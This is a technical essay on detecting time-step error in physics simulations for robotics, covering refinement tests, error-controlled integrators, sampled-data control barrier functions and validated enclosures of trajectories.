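The solver needs a separate check because stopping it early leaves an error that may not shrink with h. One rule of thumb comes from CENIC, Kurtz and Castro's error-controlled integrator, which sets its solver's tolerance to a thousandth of the accuracy the user requests, with a minimum of 10⁻⁸.

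Contact forces can expose an error before the score does. Kurtz and Castro simulated a gripper that held a 1 cm peg in a gap 0.01 mm too narrow for it. With a third-order Runge–Kutta method, the positions looked right at first, but the contact forces were noisy, and later in the simulation the gripper dropped the peg. Penetration is just as easy to overlook. When the researchers dropped a model of the four-legged robot Spot with a 1 ms step, it sank up to 3.1 cm into the ground in MuJoCo and 6.4 mm in CENIC's fixed-step mode, yet both motions looked plausible. (The two engines' default contacts differ in stiffness, so these figures don't isolate time-step error.)

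### Observed order and the limit

If the error is proportional to hᵖ, three scores are enough to calculate the order p and the score that an infinitely small step would give. With f₁ for the score at h, f₂ at h/2 and f₃ at h/4,

p = log₂[(f₁ − f₂) / (f₂ − f₃)]

limit = f₃ − (f₂ − f₃) / (2ᵖ − 1)

Take an invented policy that scores 12.0, 6.1 and 3.2. The differences are 5.9 and 2.9, so the order is 1.02, close to the 1 that theory predicts for Euler's method. With p = 1, the limit is 3.2 − 2.9 = 0.3, so time-step error produced 11.7 of the original 12.0 points. (The unrounded order gives a limit of 0.4.)

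Other invented scores show what else can happen.

| Scores at h, h/2 and h/4 | Order | Limit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.0, 6.1, 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | Almost all of the score was error |
| 12.0, 11.8, 11.7 | 1.0 | 11.6 | The behavior solves the simulated equations |
| 12.0, 11.9, 4.0 | None | Unknown | The exploit fails below a certain step size |
| 12.0, 12.3, 11.6 | None | Unknown | Random variation hides any trend |

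Tunneling can produce the pattern in the third row, because a body stops passing through a wall once the step is short enough for the engine to detect the collision. But tunneling can also persist at every step size tested. If a 1 mm wire hits a 1 mm sheet at 10 m/s, the engine misses 95% of collisions at h = 4 ms and still misses 80% at 1 ms. For thin objects, a researcher should also run a swept collision test on the recorded path.

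Engineers have long used these formulas to check fluid simulations. The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence* works through an example that computes the pressure recovered in an air inlet on three grids, each twice as fine as the last. It notes that the same method applies to time steps. The theoretical order is 2, but the order calculated from the three results is 1.79. The limit is 0.9713, with an error band of about 0.1%.

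The tutorial calculates this band by multiplying the estimated error of the finest run by a safety factor of 1.25. It recommends 3 instead when there are only two runs. For the invented policy, the band is 1.25 × 2.9, or about 3.6 points on either side of 3.2. The test therefore shows that most of the 12.0 was error but doesn't determine whether the true score is 0 or 3.

The best way to test whether the error is proportional to h is a fourth run at h/8, where the policy should score about 1.8 if it is. The tutorial also compares the error bands of successive pairs of runs, but this check is weak when the order is estimated from the same three runs, because it then reduces algebraically to the ratio of the two finest results. That ratio is 1.002 in the tutorial's example, but it would be close to 1 for any two similar results.

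An unexpectedly low order of convergence can help locate a fault. In *Short-term Time Step Convergence in a Climate Model*, Wan, Rasch and colleagues (2015) expected order 1 and measured 0.4, so halving the step removed only about a quarter of the error. They tested parts of the model separately and traced most of the error to its treatment of clouds. A robotics researcher could do the same by disabling friction, joint limits or the controller one at a time.

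### When contact is chaotic

These formulas assume that the score changes smoothly with h, but contact can make the outcome of a single run almost arbitrary. Chung and Pollard (2016), in *Predictable behavior during contact simulation*, pushed the top of a simulated cube for 0.1 s in four engines, varying the strength and direction of the push, and recorded which side ended up on top. Every run used a 1 ms step. Below about 50 N, the outcome generally changed in an orderly way. With harder pushes, the cube left the ground, and small differences in how it landed could change the result.

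Changing the step size also changes the landing slightly, so a different outcome at h/2 doesn't prove that the original one was an artifact. A regular pattern of outcomes also doesn't prove that an engine is accurate. Chung and Pollard had tuned each engine to match an exact solution for a cube rolling down a slope. MuJoCo matched it best overall, but the low damping needed for that match made its outcomes less predictable in the pushing test.

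One remedy is to compare distributions. The researcher runs the policy many times at each step size, from slightly different starting states, and compares the average score, the spread and the rate of rare events such as ejections. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, 100 runs per step size are enough to measure the difference between two averages to within about 0.3 points, which is easily precise enough to detect a drop like that of the policy whose score fell from 12.0 to 6.1.

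Small exploits take far more runs to detect. If time-step error makes a walking robot 5% faster, its average score might fall from 12.0 to 11.7 and then 11.55 as the time step shrinks. Measuring the second difference, 0.15, to within 0.03 would take about 9,000 runs per step size. Engines that simulate thousands of robots in parallel can do that many.

The other remedy is to compare runs before chaos greatly amplifies their small differences. Erez, Tassa and Todorov used this method to compare five engines in *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (2015). They first ran each engine with a step of 1/64 ms to get a reference motion. Then they restarted the engine from points along that motion with steps of up to 32 ms, and measured how far the new motion strayed from the reference over a short interval. Longer runs would have been misleading because, once two motions have separated, further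 separation may be physically correct.

Erez and colleagues also had a simulated hand grip an object while the arm swung around, and looked for the largest time step at which the hand kept hold of it. That step was 1/32 ms for Bullet, 1/4 ms for the Open Dynamics Engine, 2 ms for PhysX and 16 ms for MuJoCo. Every engine held the object when the step was small enough, so the drops at larger steps were artifacts. Erez and colleagues developed MuJoCo, as they acknowledge, and all these engines have changed since. Still, the largest workable steps differed by a factor of 512, so a step that works in one engine may not work in another.

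Climate modelers have used both remedies. In one version of an atmospheric model, temperature differences of about 10⁻¹⁴ degrees could grow to a tenth of a degree within a few time steps. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A new and inexpensive non-bit-for-bit solution reproducibility test*, describe an earlier method that compares the statistics of year-long simulations with those of 151 reference runs. Their own method uses a small set of runs covering only minutes of simulated time. It compares runs with 2 s steps to reference runs with 1 s steps from the same starting states and tests the differences statistically.

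Wan and colleagues designed this method to catch unintended changes to the program, but one of their results also matters for robotics. They raised a humidity threshold that controls cloud formation from 0.8 to 0.9. At the model's usual step of 1,800 s, time-step error hid the effect of this change on the temperature after one simulated hour. The effect was clear at much smaller steps. A coarse step can therefore hide real differences between two designs as well as create false ones.

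### What a stable score leaves open

A score can stop changing as the time step shrinks and still be wrong. Friction models that need a little sliding produce creep at any step size, and part of the gliding in some contact solvers also remains. In the comparison by Erez and colleagues, PhysX and Havok left out Coriolis forces, which arise when parts move within a rotating system, so refining the step brought the motion closer to the solution of the wrong equations. The NPARC Alliance warns that fluid simulations can also converge to a value that differs from the true physical solution.

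A policy with a physically sound gait can also fail at a smaller step, so failure alone does not show that the policy is an exploit. A joint's effective damping can change with the step size h, and a policy trained at only one step size may stumble when it does. A score that falls gradually, with order 1, as h shrinks is better evidence of an exploit than a robot that suddenly falls over. If a little retraining at the smaller step restores the gait, the researcher can repeat the test on the retrained policy.

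Testing a frozen policy at a smaller step shows whether one behavior depended on time-step error, while retraining shows what an optimizer can achieve at the new step. The retrained policy may find a new exploit. Under explicit Euler, for example, a policy can restore the error per step that existed before h was halved by making a part vibrate twice as fast. A policy that scores high after retraining at h/4 therefore needs its own test at h/8 and h/16.

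Shortening T during retraining makes the result even harder to interpret, because learning becomes harder when decisions are closer together. A retrained policy might score poorly because the algorithm failed to learn, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that an exploit had disappeared.

### Replaying commands or rerunning the policy

A researcher can let the frozen policy react to the new simulation, or replay the commands it sent in the original run. Letting the policy react is the better way to measure the score, because it can correct small deviations as it would on a real robot. But it may also hit the favorable moment for a false bounce again, because it can respond to the changed timing.

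Replayed commands cannot adapt in this way, but they also cannot correct a robot's balance. If a robot's tilt grows exponentially at a rate of 5 per second, a deviation of 0.001 radians reaches 0.15 radians in one second and more than a right angle in 1.5 seconds. A replay of a sound walking gait can therefore end in a fall. Replay works better for a short throw, or for a robot that would stay upright without corrections.

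Restarting the simulation at short intervals, as Erez and colleagues did, avoids much of this problem. The researcher loads a recorded state every 0.1 s, replays the commands for the next 0.1 s at a much smaller h, and compares the energy and positions at the end. A deviation has little time to grow, and the interval with the largest difference shows where to look for the exploit. SimuGuard's replays are similar, although they changed contact settings instead of h. The recording has to include everything the engine carries from one step to the next, or the restart will change the motion.

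### Letting the simulator choose its steps

Error-controlled integration builds a small refinement test into every step. CENIC, which Kurtz and Castro introduced in November 2025, uses a method called step doubling:

1. It computes the new state with one full step of length h.
2. It starts again from the same state and takes two steps of h/2.
3. It calculates e, the largest difference between the two sets of positions, after scaling each coordinate to a common unit.
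4. If e is no larger than the requested accuracy ε, it keeps the result of the two half steps. Otherwise it discards both results and tries a shorter step.

For a method of order 1, the difference between the two results is proportional to h². The next step is therefore

new h = 0.9·h·√(ε/e)

The factor of 0.9 makes the next attempt more likely to succeed. CENIC lengthens a step only if the increase is at least 20%, never more than fivefold at once, and never beyond the user's maximum.

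For example, when a ball falls without contact, CENIC's method reduces to semi-implicit Euler, and its two results differ by gh²/4, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the accuracy is 1 mm and the first attempt uses h = 40 ms, the difference is 3.9 mm and CENIC rejects the step. The rule then gives h = 18.2 ms, which reduces the difference to 0.81 mm, and CENIC accepts the step.

The comparison leaves out velocities because they change abruptly on impact. Suppose a ball hits the ground and leaves it at 1 m/s, and the two results differ by 1 ms on when it bounces. The velocities can then differ by 2 m/s, although the positions differ by no more than 2 mm. Including velocities would force CENIC to take tiny steps at every impact. Leaving them out made it about ten times faster in Kurtz and Castro's tests. They argue that omitting velocities is safe because their contact solver gives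 consistent friction forces at any step size.

A velocity error of δ changes the position by only about δ·h within the step, so an error of up to ε/h could still pass. With an accuracy of 1 mm and a 1 ms step, that is 1 m/s. The next comparison would not reveal the error, because both results would start from the same wrong velocity. This is a worst case, but optimizers search for such cases.

### The suction gripper and the dish rack

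Kurtz and Castro tested CENIC on a vacuum gripper with light, spring-mounted suction cups. Each cup pulled on objects within 4 cm, with a force that rose to 50 N at contact. With a fixed step of 10 ms, a box passed deep into the gripper within half a second. Holding the force constant for a whole step can easily cause this. On a 100 g part, 50 N adds 5 m/s in 10 ms. Semi-implicit Euler then moves the part 5 cm in that same step, farther than the suction reaches.

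With an accuracy of 10⁻³, CENIC kept the box outside the gripper. The researchers credit both error control and the implicit treatment of the suction force, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

In their most realistic test, a person remotely operated a real robot to drop a spatula, a spoon and a mug into a thin-walled bin, then tip them onto a wire dish rack. The researchers replayed the recorded arm motion in simulation with different settings and looked for objects that rattled or passed through each other.

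| Setting | Speed relative to real time | Visible artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 10⁻¹ | 218% | Yes |
| Accuracy 10⁻² | 463% | Yes |
| Accuracy 10⁻³ | 342% | No |
| Accuracy 10⁻⁴ | 132% | No |
| Fixed step, 20 ms | 102% | Yes |
| Fixed step, 10 ms | 180% | Yes |
| Fixed step, 2 ms | 43% | Yes |
| Fixed step, 1 ms | 21% | No |

Error control and the 1 ms fixed step both removed the visible artifacts, but error control ran 16 times as fast. It took short steps mainly during complex collisions, such as when the objects landed on the rack, and long steps once they had settled. The simulated objects did not follow exactly the same paths as the real ones, which the researchers attribute to chaotic dynamics and to replaying the motion without feedback.

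This is good evidence that error control can make contact simulation accurate with a practical amount of computation. It is weaker evidence about exploits, because Kurtz and Castro judged the artifacts by eye in a single scene and no optimizer was searching for them. They leave policy learning to future work.

The speeds also come from simulating one scene at a time on one processor thread, whereas reinforcement learning often simulates thousands of robots in parallel. For now, a practical compromise may be to train in a fast fixed-step engine and use error control to check the finished policies. If the check uses a different engine, the contact model changes too, so a lower score could come from either the new contact model or the reduced time-step error.

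### What an error estimate can miss

The error estimate measures how much two approximations disagree, so it can be smaller than the true error if both are wrong in the same way. For example, both may miss the same brief event in a section of the simulated path.

Suppose someone throws the 20 mm ball horizontally at 10 m/s toward a wall 10 mm thick, and an integrator with step doubling checks for overlaps only at the start of each full or half step. Gravity again leads to steps of 18.2 ms, so the ball moves 91 mm in each half step. It overlaps the wall for only 30 mm of travel, so about two throws in three go through. In those throws, the full step and the half steps both miss the wall, so the estimated error stays at 0.81 mm even though the ball ends up on the wrong side.

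An accuracy of 0.1 mm would shorten the steps just enough to catch this ball, but a faster ball could still get through. Kurtz and Castro acknowledge that CENIC doesn't guarantee thin objects will stay apart. They recommend starting with an accuracy slightly smaller than the smallest important feature in the scene and adjusting it as needed. For the 10 mm wall, that would be just under 10 mm, which is almost a hundred times too loose to catch this ball. A swept test or a limit on the distance traveled per step addresses the problem more directly.

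Small errors can also add up, because ε limits the estimated error of each step, not the total. In the falling-ball example, every accepted step moves the ball 0.81 mm too far, so after one second, or 55 steps, it is 4.5 cm too low. A policy that made such errors add up in one direction could drift across the floor at 4.5 cm/s without any rejected steps.

Error control is harder to manipulate than the rule that Cheney's soft robots exploited, which lengthened h for bodies with fewer cells, but a result obtained with it still needs a refinement test. With CENIC, the researcher would tighten ε instead of reducing h directly. The step is proportional to √ε, so dividing ε by four roughly halves the steps set by error control, and the three runs should use ε, ε/4 and ε/16.

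### Adaptive steps and gradients

Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control*, added error control to MuJoCo, so researchers can change the time-stepping while keeping MuJoCo's contact model. Their software, DiffMJX, extends a version of MuJoCo that can calculate gradients for an optimizer to follow. DiffMJX usually compares the results of a fifth-order and a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method instead of using step doubling.

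In one study, researchers threw simulated objects onto a hard surface and measured how far they traveled. With a fixed step of 2 ms, the distance repeatedly rose and fell as the throwing speed gradually increased, because the impact came at different points within a step. The gradient fluctuated even more. In the test with a cube, error control reduced the errors in distance and gradient by several orders of magnitude for the same computing time.

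Each parallel simulation sets its own time steps, so a collision in one doesn't slow the others. Some false gradients remained for cubes, cylinders and capsules because the collision code switched abruptly between cases, such as a cylinder lying flat or tilted. Paulus and colleagues had to smooth those switches separately.

The study also used recordings of a real 10 cm acrylic cube to test whether an optimizer could estimate the cube's size from its motion. With fixed steps and smoothed collision code, the estimate was off by about 5%, and error control improved it considerably. The ripples also affect policies, since an optimizer searching for the longest throw will tend to settle on a false peak. But the study didn't measure whether policies trained with error control exploit the simulator less.

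One of its simplest examples shows how refinement can fix a result without fixing its gradient. A point starts at height q above a floor and falls at 1 m/s, without gravity. When the engine first finds it below the floor, it reverses the velocity. If this happens after n steps out of a total of N, the final height is

q + (N − 2n)·h

In reality, starting 1 mm higher delays the bounce by 1 ms, so the point ends 1 mm lower and the correct gradient is −1. In the simulation, a tiny increase in q usually leaves n unchanged, so the gradient is +1. Each time q rises by h, n increases by one and the final height suddenly drops by 2h. As h shrinks, these jumps become smaller and the final height converges to the correct value, but the gradient between jumps stays at +1. An optimizer that follows this gradient will move the starting point in the wrong direction, however small h is.

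## Is a system that is safe at every sample also safe in between?

A refinement test compares a simulator's results at sampled instants, so a result can converge without anyone checking the moments in between. Suppose the tip of a robot arm must not cross a line. We can describe this limit with a barrier function b, which is at most zero exactly when the arm is safe. Here, b is the distance by which the tip has crossed the line. At one control decision, the tip is on the line and moving outward at 0.2 m/s, and the controller accelerates it inward at 20 m/s² for one control period, T = 20 ms. At the end of the period, the tip is back on the line. Both samples are safe, but halfway between them the tip was 1 mm over the line.

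The arm therefore lacks inter-sample safety, or safety at every instant, including those between the controller's samples. Collision detection fails in the same way when a ball tunnels through a wall between two steps.

### How far b can rise

If b is at most zero at both ends of a period and never changes faster than L, it can be above zero only briefly, because it needs time to come back down. The highest it can get is

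LT/2

If the second derivative of b is at most η in size, the highest path between two zeros is the parabola ½η·t·(T − t), which peaks halfway through the period at

ηT²/8

With T = 20 ms, L = 2 m/s and η = 20 m/s², the speed bound is 20 mm and the acceleration bound is 1 mm. The arm in the example reaches the acceleration bound exactly. Halving T halves the speed bound and divides the acceleration bound by four.

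The acceleration bound does not hold through an impact, because the velocity of a rigid body jumps, which no finite η allows. Suppose the tip crosses the line at 2 m/s, strikes an obstacle 20 mm beyond it and bounces back at the same speed. It is on the line again at the next sample, after going 20 times as far past it as the acceleration bound allows. A soft contact keeps η finite, but too large for the bound to be much use. If a 1 kg body lands at 2 m/s on a floor with a stiffness of 1,000,000 N/m, it decelerates at up to 2,000 m/s², which raises the acceleration bound to 100 mm.

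The speed bound still holds after an impact only if the body leaves no faster than L. A simulated body may well leave faster, as the can that PhysX ejected at 22 m/s shows.

### Control barrier functions

A controller also needs a rule for choosing commands that keep b at or below zero. A control barrier function is a barrier function for which some available command always keeps the approach to the limit slow enough. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, write this requirement for a continuously updated command as

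db/dt ≤ α(−b)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(−b) = −κb, with a constant κ. If −b is the distance to a wall, the robot may approach at κ times that distance, so it slows down as it gets closer and never arrives. A safety filter enforces the condition by replacing a policy's command with the nearest one that satisfies it.

A held command can break this guarantee. With κ = 100 per second, a robot 20 mm from the wall may approach at 2 m/s. If it holds that speed for 20 ms, it would travel 40 mm and end up 20 mm inside the wall. A κ below 1/T would prevent the overshoot in this example, but only because the speed stays constant during the period.

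### Margins for held commands

One remedy is to demand more at each sample, so that the continuous condition stays true until the next. Breeden and colleagues subtract a margin:

db/dt ≤ α(−b) − l·T·Δ

Here Δ is the highest speed at which the state can change, so the state moves at most T·Δ in one period. The constant l limits how much the two sides of the continuous condition can drift apart per unit of that movement.

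In the wall example with κ = 25 per second, the approach speed can change by ηT = 0.4 m/s during a period, and the permitted speed can change by κLT = 1.0 m/s. The margin is therefore at least 1.4 m/s. At 0.10 m from the wall, this margin cuts the permitted speed from 2.5 to 1.1 m/s, and the robot has to stop 56 mm short of the wall.

Breeden and colleagues also derive a less cautious condition, which lets the continuous condition fail between samples as long as b stays at or below zero:

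db/dt ≤ −γb/T − ηT/2

The number γ is greater than 0 and at most 1, and η is now an upper limit on the second derivative of b over all the states the robot could reach during the period. The proof is short. If bₖ is the value at the sample and τ is the time since then, the limit on the second derivative gives

b(τ) ≤ bₖ + τ·(db/dt) + ½ητ²

where db/dt is the rate at the sample. Inserting the condition for that rate turns this into

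b(τ) ≤ (1 − γτ/T)·bₖ − ½ητ·(T − τ)

Since bₖ is at most zero and τ lies between 0 and T, neither term can be positive. The system is therefore safe for the whole period, and the same argument applies to the next period.

At 0.10 m from the wall with γ = 0.5, the permitted closing speed is 25 × 0.10 − 0.2 = 2.3 m/s. Even if the robot accelerates toward the wall at 20 m/s² for the whole period, it covers 46 + 4 = 50 mm, so half the gap remains. A robot with a top speed of 2 m/s can approach at full speed until it is 88 mm away, and it has to stop 8 mm from the wall instead of 56 mm.

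This calculation assumes the controller can set a new speed at each decision, so η limits only how the speed changes while the command stays constant. If the controller can only accelerate or brake at 20 m/s², a robot moving at 2.3 m/s needs 13 cm to stop and will hit the wall. For such a robot, b has to include the braking distance as well as the gap.

### What the margins cost in simulation

Breeden and colleagues tested their conditions with T = 0.1 s on a simulated vehicle that had to drive around an obstacle of radius 10 units, and on a spacecraft that had to turn without pointing an instrument at the sun. The table shows how close each condition can let the vehicle get to its limit, as a value of −b. The figures use one worst-case margin for all states and the most favorable choice of α.

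| Condition | T = 0.1 s | T = 0.01 s | T = 0.001 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 420 | 0.010 |
| Margin l·T·Δ | 0.54 | 0.054 | 0.0054 |
| Second-order condition | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.0000013 |

The earlier method's margin grows exponentially with the sampling period T, which makes it useless at T = 0.1 s. With the second-order condition, making the period ten times shorter reduces the distance a hundredfold instead of tenfold.

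These differences determined whether the vehicle could reach its target. With the earlier method or the margin l·T·Δ, it turned away. When a second obstacle left a corridor 0.3 units wide, the vehicle got through only with the second-order condition, and the best of the other methods made it stop. These simulations used exact dynamics, with no contact or model error, so they show how cautious the conditions are but not how well they would work on a real robot.

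### Does a brief violation matter?

Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2022), in *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions*, define safety by the state at the samples alone. They argue that the stricter conditions for safety between samples depend on constants that are hard to estimate, and that cautious guesses restrict the robot severely. Raising the sampling rate reduces this problem, but high rates may be impractical and may excite vibrations that the model leaves out. They add that at high rates, violations between samples can be inconsequential and perhaps undetectable.

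Their alternative, practical safety, allows small violations even at the samples. It requires that a short enough control period keep every sample within any chosen distance of the safe set. They tested such controllers on single and double inverted pendulums, with control periods from 10 ms to 0.5 s. Once the period was short enough, shortening it further reduced the worst violation.

For smooth motion, the acceleration bound supports their argument. At 1,000 decisions a second and η = 20 m/s², b can rise only 0.0025 mm between safe samples. But the speed bound still allows a rise of 1 mm, and pressing 1 mm into the hard floor takes a force of 1,000 N, so whether a small excess matters depends on what b measures.

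The argument is also weaker when an optimizer chooses the motion. The arm at the start of this section could alternate between braking and accelerating at 20 m/s², switching every period. Its tip would be exactly on the line at every decision, but 1 mm over it in the middle of every second period. A training penalty computed only at the samples would always miss this vibration, so a policy could keep it if it helped the score.

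Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023), in *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, take a stricter position than Taylor and colleagues, whose paper Ames also coauthored. They first prove the common assumption that fast sampling keeps violations small. Under suitable smoothness conditions, any enlargement of the safe set, however slight, contains the whole motion if T is short enough. *Power System CBFs* (2026) derives a similar result for electricity grids, where the enlargement needed is proportional to T.

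Bahati and colleagues then remove the enlargement by adding a term to the controller that pushes the system away from the limit:

new command = old command − (1/ε)·(effect of the command on db/dt)

A smaller ε makes the push stronger. The method works only if the command can influence b everywhere on the boundary and T is short enough. The researchers acknowledge that the constants in their limit on T are hard to find and that the limit is stricter than necessary.

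In one test, a simulated car tried to travel at 22 m/s behind another moving at 13.9 m/s. When the car started at the minimum safe distance, the original controller let it get closer than that at every sampling rate shown. The adjusted controller kept the car at a safe distance when it sampled fast enough. To avoid sampling faster than necessary, the controller could also hold each command until the barrier condition was about to fail. But this requires monitoring the condition continuously, and a digital monitor would have its own gaps between samples.

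### Checking the predicted next state

Another approach avoids derivatives. Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, predict the state at the end of the period and accept a command only if

b(next sample) ≤ (1 − γ)·b(this sample) − δ

Without δ, this is a standard discrete-time barrier condition, which guarantees safety only at the samples. A margin δ of at least LT extends the guarantee to the whole period, because if b rose above zero between samples, it would not have enough time to fall to −δ by the next one.

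For the wall example, δ is 40 mm, but it needs to be that large only if the robot starts on the boundary. In every period after the first, b is at most −δ at both ends, so the speed bound implies that 20 mm would be enough, or 1 mm if the acceleration bound holds too.

The prediction also works when a command affects position only through acceleration, because a held acceleration u adds ½uT² to the position by the end of the period. Tan and colleagues tested this case by simulating a body that had to stay below a position limit, with T = 0.1 s and a starting speed of 2 units per second. The body stayed safe with δ = 0.01. But at that speed the formula requires a margin of at least 0.2, so the theorem doesn't explain why the body stayed safe.

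*Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) extends the method to moving obstacles and uncertain dynamics. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) derives conditions under which a system of several agents stays safe at all times, even though the agents hold their commands constant between samples and some of them may be hostile.

Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, show what can go wrong when a robot has a deadline as well as a safety limit. Their simulated vehicle had to pass a round obstacle and reach a target within five seconds, with T = 0.1 s. They tried four starting directions and three filters:

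| Filter | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard, checked only at samples | Crossed the obstacle's boundary from the two most direct starting directions |
| With a margin for the whole period | No command met all the requirements at some point, from every starting direction |
| With the margin, but adjustable | Safe and on time from every starting direction |

The adjustable filter can let the vehicle use up its remaining safety margin faster, but never lets the margin fall below zero. The proof of this assumes that the second derivative of the barrier condition is continuous during each period, so it doesn't cover impacts.

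### Delayed commands

Late commands make the gap longer. In *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*, Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020) simulated a two-wheeled Segway that had to stay within 0.5 m of its starting point. A standard filter kept it there at 40 decisions a second but failed at 20. It also failed when commands took effect 30 ms late, which is long enough for a robot moving at 2 m/s to travel 6 cm.

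They store the commands that have not yet taken effect and use them to predict the state in which the new command will start to act. The filter then applies the barrier condition to that state. It also allows for sensor noise and for motion during each control period, and it kept the simulated Segway safe. The delay must be known and rounded to a whole number of control periods, and the prediction error must stay within a known limit.

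### Learned controllers

Discrete-time conditions suit reinforcement learning because a simulator already supplies the state before and after each command. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) points out that a program can check such a condition from these pairs of states without calculating derivatives. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) learns the barrier function itself from one-step transitions. The filter in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a discrete-time condition. In each case, the condition applies to the state at the next sample, not to the states in between.

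In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) used a filter only during training to correct unsafe commands, and added a reward term that encouraged the policy to propose safe ones itself. The resulting policies let a Unitree G1 humanoid avoid obstacles and climb stairs without a filter.

Their theorem concerns a simplified model that moves in Euler steps. It limits b at each sample to a shrinking fraction of its starting value plus an error term that goes to zero as the step gets shorter. For example, suppose the model moves at 1 m/s and must stay inside a circle of radius 1 m, with κ = 1 per second and 10 ms steps. A step along the edge ends slightly outside the circle, and the error term allows the model to keep circling 5 mm outside it.

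Yang and colleagues conclude that continuous-time filters work in training if the time step is small enough, typically 10 ms or less, depending on the physics engine's stability limit and computing time. But a step that keeps the simulation stable can still be too long for safety, and their theorem does not cover the motion between samples. The humanoid's success is evidence that policies can learn to avoid hazards, but it doesn't prove that this policy will always avoid them.

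Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, keep the filter in the finished controller. They first train a backup policy to bring the robot quickly to a small region where a simple controller is provably safe. The filter then limits the main policy to commands after which the backup policy can still reach that region. Because the filter is part of the network during training, the main policy can learn to perform well within the filter's limits. On a lane-keeping task and a looping maneuver for a simulated quadrotor with a ten-dimensional state, the controller was safe in every test and outperformed all the alternatives.

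The proof covers the states at the samples and assumes that the program has an exact model of how each held command changes the state. Yun and colleagues extend the claim to continuous time, provided the control rate is high enough and the dynamics are suitably smooth. To rely on that claim, an engineer has to show that the robot's actual T meets the condition.

### When the samples come from a simulator

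On a real robot, each sample is a measurement of the true state, apart from sensor error. In a simulator, the sample is the result of time-stepping. If its error can change b by up to e, a simulated value of zero guarantees only that the true b is at most e. Between samples, the true b could reach

e + LT/2, or e + ηT²/8 for smooth motion

A safety claim about the continuous equations therefore requires the simulated b to stay below zero by at least this amount.

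The integration error can easily be as large as the possible excess between samples, to which it adds. If a robot accelerates at a constant 20 m/s², semi-implicit Euler with h = 5 ms moves it 1 mm too far in one control period of T = 20 ms, which equals the acceleration bound on that excess. Shortening h reduces the integration error, and shortening T reduces the possible excess between samples.

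Tan and colleagues allow for this error when they use a simulator such as MuJoCo to predict the next sample. They add a second margin to δ, equal to the largest possible prediction error. For a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method and smooth forces, this margin shrinks in proportion to T⁵, so halving T divides it by 32.

A margin for one period's error is enough on a real robot, because the filter starts each prediction from a new measurement. When an entire test runs in simulation, the error carries over from one period to the next and can grow exponentially, like the tilt of the robot in the replay example. The filter would not react to this error, because its only input is the simulated state.

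L and η also have to come from the equations, because aliasing can hide the fastest motion. At T = 20 ms, a foot that vibrates 5 mm to either side at 50 Hz appears stationary, although its speed reaches 1.6 m/s. Checking b at every physics step (h = 5 ms) instead of every 20 ms would reveal this vibration. It would also reduce the possible excess between checks to 5 mm under the speed bound and 0.06 mm under the acceleration bound. But a foot vibrating at 200 Hz would still appear stationary.

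The proof by Singletary and colleagues allows for inexact integration if the error stays inside a known set. The proof by Taylor and colleagues allows for it if the error over one period T shrinks faster than T, which they prove for Runge–Kutta methods when the forces have no jumps. A refinement test can estimate the error but can't prove a limit on it. To prove a limit, a program has to compute an enclosure, which is a set that provably contains the exact motion.

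## How can a computer enclose every continuous trajectory?

An ordinary simulator stores one state and moves it forward. A validated integrator computes an enclosure by storing a set of states instead, such as a range for every position and speed, and calculating a new set certain to contain every exact solution that starts in the old one. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, by Althoff, Frehse and Girard, uses the term reachability analysis for computing all the states a system can reach from any allowed starting state under any allowed input.

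An error estimate is much weaker than an enclosure, because it comes only from comparing two approximations. *Formally Verified Computation of Enclosures of Solutions of Ordinary Differential Equations* (Immler, 2016) describes the results of ordinary methods as approximations with no guarantee of quality. Unless the program has a bug, an enclosure fails only by becoming too wide to prove anything, which the user can see.

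### One step in two stages

Suppose a quantity x decays according to x' = −x, starts somewhere between 0.9 and 1.1, and the time step h is 0.1. The program first looks for a coarse set that holds x during the whole step. It guesses a trial set, here [0.75, 1.15]. As long as x stays in that set, its rate of change lies between −1.15 and −0.75, so at every instant of the step x lies in

[0.9, 1.1] + [0, 0.1]·[−1.15, −0.75] = [0.785, 1.1]

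This range lies inside the trial set, so the guess passes the inclusion test. Passing shows that x stays in the trial set, even though the bounds on its rate are only known to hold there. To leave, x would first have to reach the edge of the set, and until then the bounds keep it between 0.785 and 1.1. According to *Monitoring Temporal Properties using Interval Analysis* (2016), solvers of this kind use a fixed-point theorem at each step, which also proves that exactly one solution exists from each starting state.

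The second stage tightens the range at the end of the step with a Taylor expansion:

x(h) = (1 − h)·x(0) + (h²/2)·x''

where x'' is the second derivative at some unknown instant during the step. For this equation x'' equals x, so it must lie in the trial set. The result is

0.9·[0.9, 1.1] + 0.005·[0.75, 1.15] = [0.81375, 0.99575]

The program rounds the lower end down and the upper end up to four decimals, which gives [0.8137, 0.9958]. The exact range, rounded the same way, is [0.8143, 0.9954]. A real program rounds outward in every operation, so rounding errors can't cause the enclosure to miss a solution.

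The coarse trial set has little effect on the result because the program multiplies it by h²/2. Adding one more Taylor term gives the exact range to four decimals. *Algorithm for rigorous integration of Delay Differential Equations* (2016) makes the same point about its own method, in which the coarse set enters only the last and smallest term.

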